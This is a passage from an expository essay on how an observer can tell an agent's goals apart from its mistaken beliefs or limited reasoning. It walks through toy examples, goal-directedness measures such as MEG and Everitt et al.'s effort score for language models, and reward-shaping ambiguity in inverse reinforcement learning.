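Any of these mistakes can make an agent's goal hard to infer. If Sally watches Anne put the marble in the box but thinks the box is nailed shut, she may walk away and seem not to want the marble.

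*MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) extends the Markov decision process to agents that don't know all the actions open to them, such as someone who plays a video game without reading the instructions. It focuses on missing actions, on the grounds that unawareness of some states causes no major difficulty. That may be right for studying how such an agent can learn to play well, but missing states do cause difficulty for an observer trying to explain what an agent does. Suppose Sally's model includes only states in which the marble is in the basket. If she finds the basket empty, Bayesian updating doesn't determine what she should believe, so the observer has to attribute a new model to her to explain what she does next.

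An agent that merges two states loses a distinction that no amount of thought will recover, whereas splitting a state loses nothing but makes more work. Shallow Green is bad at planning ahead, so it relies on a small database of endgame positions from which it knows how to win. One of these includes a knight, and Shallow Green doesn't recognise the same position with its other knight. This mistake matters only because its reasoning is weak. A perfect player would work out the win again, but Shallow Green may go on to lose.

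The observer also can't describe splitting with a function, because a function assigns only one output to each input. It can send two of the observer's states to one of the agent's, but it can't send one to two. Rogers therefore uses relations, which are lists of pairs that match the observer's states with the agent's. A state on either side can appear in more than one pair. One candidate framework is Stuart Armstrong's "generalized models", which Rogers discusses in a later post, *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*.

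Alternatively, Shallow Green may be an expert at the variant of chess in which its two knights really are different pieces. This explanation replaces a long list of mistakes with a single change to the reference model. The observer can ignore the complexity of the reference model only when every explanation shares it, so a fair comparison has to count the variant's extra rules. The observer also has to explain why Shallow Green never objects when its opponents, who are playing ordinary chess, keep making moves that the variant forbids. The variant is still the better explanation if it predicts enough of the moves that had looked like blunders.

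### Poisonous berries

When the agent's model differs from the observer's, the observer has to decide what the goal looks like in the agent's version. Rogers starts with a reward function on the reference model and carries it across. (Whether goals really belong in the agent's own model is a further question.)

Suppose an animal lives among sweet berries and poisonous ones that look and smell the same to it. The observer can tell them apart, and gives the sweet ones a reward of +2 and the poisonous ones −100. The animal's model has only one kind of berry, so the reward for eating one is the average of the two values, weighted by how common each kind is. If a fraction q of the berries are poisonous, this is:

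−100q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 102q

The result is negative when q is greater than 2/102, or 1/51, so the animal should leave all the berries alone once there is more than one poisonous berry for every 50 sweet ones. If it could eat something else worth +1 instead, it should give up the berries when more than 1 in 102 is poisonous.

An observer who sees the animal walk past ripe, sweet berries may conclude that it doesn't like them. With the same reward function, if only 1 berry in 200 is poisonous, the average reward is about +1.5 and the animal should eat them. It will then sometimes poison itself, and an observer who saw only those meals might think it wanted the poison.

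Transferring a goal from the reference model to the agent's model is less straightforward when the agent distinguishes states that the reference model treats as one. Both of Shallow Green's knights would get the same value, because the reference model doesn't distinguish them. If Shallow Green were more careful with one knight than the other, the observer would have to add that preference to the goal separately.

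### The wasp in the sugar trap

Rogers devised the layers partly to deal with the wasp that drowns in a trap. Some invented numbers show how they help. Suppose a wasp can visit either a flower or a trap full of sugar water. Bringing home sugar from the flower is worth 1, and bringing home the richer sugar from the trap is worth 5. Only one in 50 wasps that enter the trap gets out.

Suppose first that the observer explains the wasp's behaviour by a goal and the facts alone. If the wasp wants to bring sugar home, the flower is worth 1 and the trap is worth 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, so it should go to the flower. Instead it goes into the trap, and it nearly always fails to bring sugar home. The goal of being in the trap correctly predicts this choice, and the wasp nearly always achieves it.

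Rogers keeps the sugar goal but changes the model attributed to the wasp. The arrow that leads out of the trap has a probability of 0.02 in the observer's graph and a higher one in the wasp's. The trap looks better than the flower to the wasp if 5 times its believed chance of escape is more than 1. Any believed chance above one in five is therefore enough, and the observer doesn't need to know the exact figure. With this single mistake added, the goal of bringing sugar home also predicts that the wasp will enter the trap.

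Both explanations now account for that one flight equally well, and the wish to be trapped is slightly simpler because it needs no mistaken belief. The sugar explanation is better because it also explains why wasps visit flowers and carry food back to the nest. A wish to be trapped explains neither. If wasps wanted to be trapped, they would also be just as keen on traps without sugar, which is implausible.

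The observer could also add limits on the wasp's knowledge, which affect how quickly it finds food, and on its reasoning, since it may misjudge how much it can carry. Neither is needed to explain why it enters the trap. Overestimating its chance of escape would explain that, but so would other mistakes. The wasp might treat traps and flowers as the same kind of thing, like the animal with the berries. Or it might know that some sweet-smelling places are traps, but not which ones. A clear view of the trap would help a wasp that was unsure what it was looking at, but not one that recognised the trap and expected to get out.

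It may seem too easy to defend a goal-based explanation by supposing that the agent is mistaken. Rogers conjectures that we could reconcile a simple goal with any behaviour by attributing a contrived enough model to the agent. The wasp's mistake is more credible than such a model because it is small and concerns a trap, which people designed to be easy to enter and hard to leave.

### Ignorance and poor reasoning

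An agent can have all the relevant information and still choose badly. A chess player who sees the whole board and knows the rules can still overlook a forced checkmate. Rogers compares Shallow Green with Deep Blue, a much stronger program, and finds that Deep Blue can search further ahead and is better at judging the positions it finds. The limit on search is easy to record as the largest number of positions the program can examine per move. Judgement is harder to describe. An ideal player would rate a position by the chance of winning from it, whereas a weak one might just count the pieces on each side.

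People also fall short of ideal reasoning. Prystawski and colleagues (2020) modelled how people pursue goals in a complex, changing environment, assuming limited attention and planning ability. In their experiment, people were substantially less efficient than an optimal agent and approached the task in a qualitatively different way. This qualitative difference is a problem for explanations that rely on the rationality parameter alone, because that parameter only makes an agent choose the best action less reliably.

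A rough test for telling ignorance from poor reasoning is to ask whether information or more time to think would help. Telling Sally where the marble is would fix her mistake, but more time to think would not. More time might help the chess player, who can already see the whole board. But the test doesn't always give a clear answer. In liar's dice, the probabilities follow from the rules and the number of dice, but few people can calculate them at the table. A player who gets them wrong has biased beliefs, which belong to the knowledge layer, but the cause is a failure of reasoning. Telling the player the odds would help, and so would more time to calculate them.

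Memory causes a similar problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* lists three limits that apply to every agent with a body: its senses can distinguish only so much, it can process information only so fast, and its memory is imperfect. The limit on the senses clearly causes ignorance and the limit on processing clearly affects reasoning, but imperfect memory could count as either. Suppose the agent with 65% reliable hearing knows how poor its hearing is but remembers only the last two sounds. It can never be more than 78% sure where the tiger is. Even at that level of certainty, opening a door would bring an average reward of −14.7, so it does best to go on listening for ever. It may have heard more than enough sounds to locate the tiger, but it can't combine them. It would seem uninterested in the reward to an observer who didn't know about its memory.

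The reasoning layer has a further problem, which Rogers suspects may be central to understanding goal-directedness. Suppose we explain Shallow Green's play by saying that it wants to win but uses the shortcut of always making the move that leaves it furthest ahead in pieces. If the shortcut predicts every move, the wish to win no longer explains anything. We could replace it with a wish to lose, or remove it, and the predictions would be the same. The formal scheme does not require a shortcut to have any connection with the goal it is supposed to serve.

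We can test whether the goal still helps explain the agent's play by looking at positions where the goal conflicts with the shortcut of counting pieces. Suppose Shallow Green can either capture a queen or give checkmate on the next move. Piece-counting is enough to explain its play if it takes the queen, but if it gives checkmate, the explanation also needs the goal of winning.

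## How an agent's ignorance changes whether it looks goal-directed

A simple rule may predict behaviour as well as a goal does, as Shallow Green's piece-counting showed. Researchers have devised numerical measures of when a goal is the better explanation. These measures compare what a system does with what someone pursuing the goal would do, so they all depend on a description of the world. If the observer's description differs from the agent's, an agent that is pursuing a goal can look as if it has none.

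### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. An agent chooses actions because they serve a goal, whereas a device follows a rule that links each input directly to an output. A falling stone is easier to treat as a device, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. The part of AlphaGo that suggests moves only reacts to the current position, but describing it as wanting to win is much simpler than listing all its weights. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe as an agent or a device.

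They tried this out on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation covers every rule that picks the next move from the last move and whatever is directly ahead. The agent explanation covers every way of heading for one of the balloons, with some probability ε of making a move that isn't the best. Let D be the average probability that the device rules give to the observed moves, and A the average for the balloon-seekers. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

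P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

Suppose there is only one balloon, and the triangle takes ten steps straight towards it across open floor. At each step, one of the four moves is best. If every ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance, A is 1/11. D is 3! × 10! / 13! = 1/286, which is lower because a rule could just as well have sent the triangle in any other direction. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 96%.

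Suppose someone has moved the balloon to a spot behind the triangle. The triangle doesn't know this and takes the same ten steps, all of which are now in the wrong direction. D stays the same, but A falls to (1/3)¹⁰ × 1/11, or about 1 in 650,000, and the probability that the triangle is an agent falls to about 1 in 2,300. If the observer instead works out the best moves from the triangle's outdated map, the probability goes back up to 96%.

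The general theory allows for this, because the agent's model of its environment can be imperfect and can improve with experience. But in their experiments, Orseau and colleagues worked out the best moves from the true map. These are some of the results:

| Path | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
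| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | Almost 100,000 to 1 |
| Making 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is better evidence of an agent than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is much harder to reach. On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device explanation fit this path better if an agent had to keep one goal, but the agent explanation fit far better if agents could occasionally change goals. An agent that found its balloon missing and looked elsewhere might take a similar path without changing its goal.

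### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(action) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. The calculation has four steps:

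1. For each value of the rationality parameter β, work out how an agent that reliable would pursue the goal.
2. Find the probability, π_β, that this gives to each action the real agent took.
3. Compare its logarithm with the logarithm of 1/n, the probability from random guessing.
4. Keep the value of β that gives the highest score.

"Maximum entropy" means that π_β is the most random policy that earns a given average reward, so using π_β assumes nothing about the agent except how well the agent pursues the goal.

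In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its goal-directedness score is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 with natural logarithms. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where the agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for the goal it was pursuing. In a separate experiment, a policy that moved at random one time in ten scored only 2.4. The score probably drops so steeply because MEG assigns a low probability to serious mistakes, and a random step beside a cliff can be a very serious one. An agent that didn't know where the cliff was would make serious mistakes too.

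The same slightly random policy scored 26.1 when a neural network was used to find the reward function that fitted it best. Someone who trusted the highest score would have attributed a different goal to the policy.

MacDermott and colleagues calculate π_β from how the world really behaves, but the observer can still allow for some ignorance by specifying which facts each decision can depend on. Suppose Anne moves the marble one day in ten and Sally always opens the basket. If the observer specifies that Sally can't see the marble, opening the basket is the best she can do, and the hypothesis that she wants the marble scores 1 bit a day. If the observer wrongly assumes she can see through the lids, she seems to choose the right container only 90% of the time, and the score falls to 0.53 bits.

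This handles limited knowledge but not inaccurate beliefs. If Anne started moving the marble nine days in ten and Sally didn't realise, the observer would have to use the frequency Sally believes instead of the true one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) allows for this by giving the agent its own world-model, which may not match the world; its example is a pizza drone with a mislabelled map.

### The two-box example in bits

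On the day the marble is in the box, Sally opens the basket. An explanation that gives this action probability P scores 1 + log₂ P bits. The table shows the scores at two fixed values of β and at the best non-negative value.

| Goal | World model | β = 1 | β = 5 | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | Reference model: the marble is in the box | −0.89 | −6.22 | 0 |
| Marble | Attributed model: 90% likely to be in the basket | 0.46 | 0.97 | 1 |
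| Empty container | Reference model: the marble is in the box | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Empty container | Attributed model: 90% likely to be in the basket | −0.69 | −4.80 | 0 |

(The scores of 1 are limits that Sally approaches as β grows.)

The hypothesis that Sally wants the marble predicts her behaviour no better than a coin toss under the reference model, but scores up to 1 bit under the attributed model. However, the hypothesis that she wants an empty container also scores up to 1 bit under the reference model, so an observer who never considers Sally's beliefs will find a goal that fits perfectly and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

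The published definition also allows β to be negative, which describes an agent that tends to choose what is worst for its goal. MacDermott and colleagues say that an agent that does as badly as possible scores as highly as one that does as well as possible. All four rows of the table then reach 1 bit. The two goals always tie because the reward for an empty container is 1 minus the reward for the marble, and MEG doesn't change when we multiply a reward function by a non-zero number and add a constant. We can tell from the score that Sally's action was systematically related to the marble, but not whether she was looking for it or avoiding it.

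One remedy, which they mention in a footnote, is to make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance. Under the reference model, the goal of getting the marble then scores −1 bit. This distinguishes the goals, but an observer who forgets that Sally was out of the room will now conclude that she was avoiding the marble.

The agent-and-device comparison has a similar problem, because ε can be as high as 1. Suppose Sally opens the basket n days in a row and nothing she can see ever changes. Her choices then have probability 1/(n + 1) under both explanations, wherever the marble is. The probability that she is an agent therefore stays at one half, no matter how long the observer watches.

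### Why looking can seem pointless

An observer who knows everything can easily undervalue the information an agent gains by looking. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize worth 1, and looking inside one before choosing reduces the payoff by 0.1. An agent with no idea where the prize is can expect 0.5 if it chooses straight away and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it looks first. An agent that already knows where the prize is can expect 1 without looking, so looking would only reduce its payoff.

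We can score the agent's choice to look in bits by treating it as one of three options, alongside opening either box straight away. Under the reference model, the best β gives looking a probability of 42%, compared with 33% under random guessing, so looking scores only 0.33 bits. If the observer allows for the agent's ignorance, the probability approaches 100% as β grows, and the score approaches 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options.

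The value of looking depends on how sure the agent is. If it gives one box a probability p of at least a half, looking raises its expected reward from p to 1, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1 − p in reward to look. Sally's p is 0.9, so she has no reason to give up more than 0.1 to look in the basket. An observer who knows that the marble has gone may find it strange that she doesn't look.

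Some detours are not searches for information. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents often backtrack unnecessarily in grids they can see only part of. This made it hard to tell whether the agents lacked ability or were not pursuing the goal, so the researchers used grids the agents could see in full, and also compared the agents' moves with beliefs decoded from their internal states.

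### Measuring effort against ability

Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness in language models compares performance with ability, so it can allow for some ignorance. One task is to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a reading of a block's height is typically off by 10%. A model that takes one reading of each block will put an 8 cm block and a 9 cm block in the wrong order about 20% of the time. Averaging four readings of each reduces this to about 5%.

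To set the standard, Everitt and colleagues recorded the model's errors on the separate height-estimating task and then ran 10,000 simulations. In each one, they added errors drawn from this record to the true heights from a real run of the tower task, then picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The standard is the average true height of these simulated towers. The model should achieve this height if it measures as carefully as it can, so the standard allows only for the ignorance that remains after careful measurement.

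They tested eight models on this and three other tasks, with 30 runs for each number of blocks from three to five. In one task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers, and each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. The last task combined all of these with measuring the blocks.

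Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and continued without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, which is taller than any block could be. Readings were unlimited, so the effort of looking can't explain this, though it might explain why Sally doesn't peek.

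The scores also measured effort separately from success. No model built the two towers perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly because they used nearly all of their ability. GPT-4o scored lower because it was almost perfect at building towers to order but did no better than the other models on the larger task. In a forum comment on the *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind), Thomas Kwa puts the scores of Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4's above 70%. He objects that this leaves little room to measure improvement in later models, and that the method works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts.

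We can't tell from a low score why a model held back. It might not care much about the tower, or it might wrongly believe that one reading is enough. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained it to keep answers short and finish quickly, which would give it a competing goal. They checked whether models do worse in long conversations and found that this wasn't the main reason. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't close the gap.

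### Looking purposeful by accident

The opposite error is to see a purpose where there is none. Suppose a wind-up toy always opens the basket, in a house where nobody ever moves the marble. It finds the marble every day. For the goal of getting the marble, the toy scores 1 bit a day under MEG and gets a perfect score under Everitt and colleagues' formula, although it would still open the basket if the marble were in plain view on the floor. The agent-and-device comparison does slightly better because it considers whether the toy is just following a rule, but it can't raise the probability of that explanation above 50%.

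In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C. We could say its goal is 20°C, just as we could say a rock's goal is to roll downhill. They conclude that we need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.

Luck is easier to rule out than a convenient environment. If someone tosses a coin to choose between the containers, the first choice is bound to fit one of the two goals perfectly and earn the coin 1 bit. But if the marble's location varies over ten days, the chance that the coin's choices fit the same goal on at least nine of them is only about 2%. More days like these will show that the coin isn't pursuing either goal, but watching the toy for longer won't reveal its lack of a goal if the marble never moves.

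Reaching an easy goal is also weak evidence of purpose. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target in CliffWorld from one square to four, the goal-directedness score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would have succeeded. The score stayed between 32 and 36 when a neural network could choose the reward function. The policy always went to the nearest squares of the target, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better.

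The observer's choice of possible goals must have limits. If those goals can include performing particular actions, any system without randomness gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer define goals over other variables, such as where the agent ends up.

An agent can even gather information without a purpose. Everitt and colleagues also used how many times a model measured a single block as a sign of persistence. But language models, especially weaker ones, sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, and a model in such a loop may measure a block many times without using the results.

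### Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that a goal-directedness score measures only how well the observer's formal model fits the system. Some of their examples are variations on a mouse looking for cheese.

In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, there is no cheese on the grid. No route is better than any other, so they argue that a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one trying to get cheese. But the wandering mouse's MEG score is 0, as it always is for a goal the agent can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviour comes out as equally goal-directed. That is true but fairly harmless, since MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness and behaviour on this grid doesn't provide any.

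The example is more troubling if the mouse believes there is cheese. It might search every corner methodically and still score 0 under the reference model. The observer has to use a model that contains cheese to recognise that the mouse is looking for it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and a mouse that ends up in the same black hole whichever way it goes. They accept that MEG may already handle the stone, which scores 0 because it has no choice of action. The mouse also scores 0 if its goal is to end up in the hole. They suggest that a measure like Everitt and colleagues' could in theory deal with such cases, because it allows for limited abilities. But in these cases the best possible result is the same as the result of acting at random, so its formula divides 0 by 0 and gives no score.

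Goals can also be more or less specific. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The measures can separate these goals when they predict different actions, as they did with the wide and narrow targets in CliffWorld, but not when they have always predicted the same actions. This makes it hard to say exactly what the mouse wants, but casts less doubt on the claim that it wants something.

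Adding a second mouse creates another difficulty. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it thinks the other is thinking, and the computation needed by the standard methods for such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for studying groups of agents, but a quantity that is very hard to compute can still have a definite value.

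Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to identify each network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since very different weights can do the same job. The experiment seems too weak to support this. Running each network on examples from both tasks would usually show which one it had learned, so the weights probably contained the information in a form the program couldn't read.

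Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They argue that we can measure agency only relative to a frame. The frame sets the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and determines which variables can count as causes, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. They think the choice of frame is arbitrary.

Both papers are right that a score depends on more than the agent. Sally scores 0 bits or 1 bit for the same goal, depending on the world model. But observers who agree on the world model, the goal and the permitted values of β will get the same score, just as people who share a frame of reference will measure the same speed for a train. The choice of world model doesn't have to be arbitrary either, since we can compare models by their predictions, as with Shallow Green.

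Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting agents in realistic simulations and observing how they behave under different constraints, instead of trying to measure their goals. This would probably produce better evidence than a single scene with two containers. But if an agent walked past the cheese, the observer would still need to know whether the agent had noticed it.

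## Why behaviour alone does not separate belief from goal

An observer who has seen Sally open one container knows very little about her. Watching her for longer would answer some questions, such as how often she picks at random. But even an observer who knew what she would do in every possible situation might be unable to separate what she believes from what she wants. The simplest proof concerns choices between bets.

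### Trading probability against utility

In decision theory, an outcome's utility is its value to the agent. In the standard theory, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. The agent's choices depend only on these products, and different pairs of utility and probability can have the same product.

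Suppose Sally thinks the marble is 80% likely to be in the basket and 20% likely to be in the box. She can choose between bets that pay x if it is in the basket and y if it is in the box. (Opening the basket is the bet with x = 1 and y = 0.) If a prize is worth the same to her in either case, each bet has a value of:

0.8x + 0.2y

Now suppose she thinks the two places are equally likely, but a prize is worth 1.6 times as much to her if the marble is in the basket and only 0.4 times as much if it is in the box. The value of each bet is then:

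0.5 × 1.6x + 0.5 × 0.4y = 0.8x + 0.2y

Every bet has the same value as before, so Sally makes the same choices whatever her rationality parameter is. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) gives the general formula. If an agent assigns probability p to one of two states, we can replace p with any other probability q strictly between 0 and 1 and keep the value of every bet unchanged by multiplying the agent's utilities in that state by p/q and those in the other state by (1 − p)/(1 − q). A complete record of the agent's preferences between bets therefore fits every belief except certainty.

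In the original two-box example, the matching explanations gave Sally opposite goals. Here she wants the marble in both cases, and her goals differ only in how important it is to find it in each place.

### Savage's assumption

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is the classic account of how choices can reveal beliefs. Savage assumed that utility does not depend on the state, so a prize is worth the same to Sally wherever the marble is. This rules out the weights of 1.6 and 0.4, so only the 80–20 belief fits her choices.

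The assumption is plausible for marbles but not for everything people bet on. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), a later version of Tsakas's paper, gives the example of a woman who privately thinks her husband has a 10% chance of recovering. Money may well be worth a different amount to her if he recovers. Suppose it would be worth three times as much, because they could spend it together. When she compares bets, his recovery has a weight of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and his death has a weight of 0.9. She therefore bets like someone who values money equally in both cases and thinks his chance of recovery is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%.

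An observer who makes Savage's assumption will conclude that she puts the probability at 25%, and all her bets will be consistent with this. Tsakas explains that choices can show that a description with state-independent utility exists, but not that it is the true one.

Asking the wife for a forecast and paying her for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Researchers often use scoring rules, which are payment schemes designed to make an honest forecast the most profitable one. These also assume that the prize is worth the same in every state. That isn't true for the wife, so she would do best to report 25% rather than what she believes.

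Tsakas applies this to American elections, where Democrats and Republicans report very different chances of victory. They may really disagree, or they may exaggerate because they care who wins. Suppose everyone thinks the race is even, but a prize is worth 1.5 times as much to people if their own party wins. A typical scoring rule would then lead each side to report a 60% chance for its own party. Tsakas's remedy requires each person to make one more choice, which shows whether their report was too high or too low but not what they actually believe. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) lists insurance, legal judgments, property and medicine as other areas where utility may depend on the state of the world.

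### An environment for every policy

A long series of actions might reveal more than a bet, which is an unusually simple choice. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) considers an observer who knows a system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received. The observer tries to explain this policy by describing an environment that the system might believe it is in. The description covers what the system will sense after each action and when it will succeed. The system's goal is to succeed at least once, though it may be unable to tell whether it has.

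This imagined environment combines a belief with a goal, and it need not resemble the real one. A policy is uniquely optimal for such an environment if every other policy has a lower chance of success there. McGregor and colleagues show that the policies that are uniquely optimal for some environment of this kind are exactly the deterministic ones, which never leave an action to chance.

The proof appears in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). To show that any deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some environment, it constructs one with these rules:

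- At every step, the agent receives a random input and has a 3/4 chance of success.
- This continues for as long as the agent does exactly what the policy prescribes.
- If the agent ever does anything else, it can never succeed from then on.

An agent that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. An agent that gets its first action wrong has only one chance, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. If its first wrong action is the third, it gets three chances and succeeds with probability 1 − (1/4)³, or about 98%. Because the inputs are random, any situation the policy covers could arise, so deviating in any of them makes success less likely.

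A policy that involves chance can't be uniquely optimal because it is a mixture of other policies. If Sally tosses a coin to choose a container, her chance of success is the average of her chances if she always chose the basket and if she always chose the box. That average can't be higher than both chances, so at least one of those policies does at least as well as tossing the coin.

The theorem covers the wind-up toy that always opens the basket. The toy does exactly what an ideal agent would do if it believed that opening the box even once would ruin its chances for ever. McGregor and colleagues conclude that optimal behaviour has no special feature, apart from being deterministic, that would let an observer recognise an agent. They doubt that attributing such a belief is often useful, but their framework does not yet provide a way to judge which explanations are better. Most people would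 reject this explanation of the toy, but the toy's behaviour does not contradict it.

Whether any goal makes a behaviour uniquely best can depend on the agent's memory. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* uses a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. A motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver wants to take the second one but can't remember having passed any. Always leaving and always continuing both fail. If the driver leaves at each exit with probability q, the chance of success is (1 − q) × q, which is highest when q is 1/2. Tossing a coin at every exit is therefore the uniquely best policy for a driver with no memory, although it succeeds only 25% of the time. An observer who assumed that the driver had a normal memory would find no goal for which tossing a coin was uniquely best.

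### When updating depends on the goal

To update the beliefs attributed to an agent, an observer would normally apply Bayes' rule to what the agent has done and sensed. McGregor and colleagues show that this can give the wrong answer in their framework. For the agent's behaviour to remain optimal, the observer must update as though the agent had also learned that it hasn't succeeded yet, even if it has. They call this value-laden filtering.

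In McGregor and colleagues' example, an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step but can't tell whether it did. If it succeeded, it is now in environment X, where action A would bring a second success. If it failed, it is in environment Y, where it needs action B to succeed. The agent is probably in X, but its best choice is B because a second success would gain it nothing. If both actions are completely reliable, B guarantees at least one success, whereas A leaves a 10% chance of never succeeding.

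An observer who sees the agent choose B could say that the agent believes it is in Y, the belief that value-laden filtering gives. The observer could also say that the agent is 90% sure it is in X but doesn't care about a second success. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives this belief if the observer first rewrites the environment so that success can happen only once. Both accounts predict the same actions, so how confident the agent seems that it is in X depends on how the observer describes its goal.

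### More unknowns than data

Economists have a different way of showing the problem, which is to count the unknowns. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. Take a Markov decision process with two states and two actions. The policy has only two free numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each state. An explanation of the policy has nine:

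- one discount factor, which says how much a reward loses value with each step the agent has to wait for it
- four rewards, one for each action in each state
- four transition probabilities, which give the agent's beliefs about the chance that each action in each state leads to the first state.

With ten states and three actions, the policy has 20 free numbers and the explanation has 301. Observing the agent for longer makes the estimates of those 20 numbers more accurate, but it doesn't provide any new ones.

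Even if the observer knows the discount factor and the transitions, two numbers are not enough to determine four rewards. Computer scientists describe what remains open as reward shaping. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each state. If γ is the discount factor, we can replace the reward r for taking action a in state s with:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

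Shaping a reward adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. These changes cancel out over time, except for the subtraction for leaving the starting state, which the agent can't avoid. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the shaped reward produces the same policy as the original in the standard model, where agents choose better actions more often but not always. Kang also cites a proof by Magnac and Thesmar (2002) that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left in the reward when the transitions and the discount factor are known.

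### The playroom and the left-hand door

Reward shaping can turn one goal into another. Suppose Sally moves between a kitchen and a playroom, and each room has two doors. The left door always takes her to the playroom and the right door to the kitchen, even when that is the room she just left. She gets a reward of 1 for every step she starts in the playroom, and her discount factor is 0.5. Let h be 1 for the playroom and 0 for the kitchen.

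| Room | Door | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Left | 0 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Kitchen | Right | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Playroom | Left | 1 | 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 |
| Playroom | Right | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

Under the original reward, Sally likes being in the playroom. Under the shaped reward, she likes going through left-hand doors and doesn't care where they lead. Both rewards predict that in either room she will take the left door 62% of the time if her rationality parameter is 1, and 92% of the time if it is 5.

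Suppose Anne changes the house so that the left doors lead to the kitchen and the right doors to the playroom. If Sally likes the playroom and knows about the change, she will take the right door 62% of the time (or 92%). If she likes left-hand doors, she will use them as often as before. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that rewards which fit equally well can predict different behaviour when the transitions change. This matters to economists because they use inferred preferences to predict the effects of untried policies, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars.

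Some predictions are the same whichever of the two goals we attribute to Sally. If Anne left the doors unchanged but gave Sally a sweet each time she used the right one, we would predict the same response under either goal, because the sweet adds the same amount to both rewards.

The change to the house may not reveal Sally's goal. If she switches to the right door, she probably likes the playroom. But if she keeps using the left door, the observer still has to decide whether she has a different goal or does not know that the doors now lead somewhere else.

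Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state, called the anchor action. Suppose the observer assumes that the right door is worth 0 to Sally in both rooms. Only two rewards are then unknown, and the policy has two numbers, so the only solution is that she likes left-hand doors.

Kang calls the choice of anchor a normalisation because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the choice "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions. Both are right, but the warning matters more to someone who wants to know Sally's goal. If she really likes the playroom, the right door is worth 1 to her when she is in the playroom, so the observer's anchor is wrong, and so is their prediction of what she will do when the doors change. Anchors are safer when there is independent evidence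 for their value. For example, in Rust's model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known cost.

### Why simplicity is not enough

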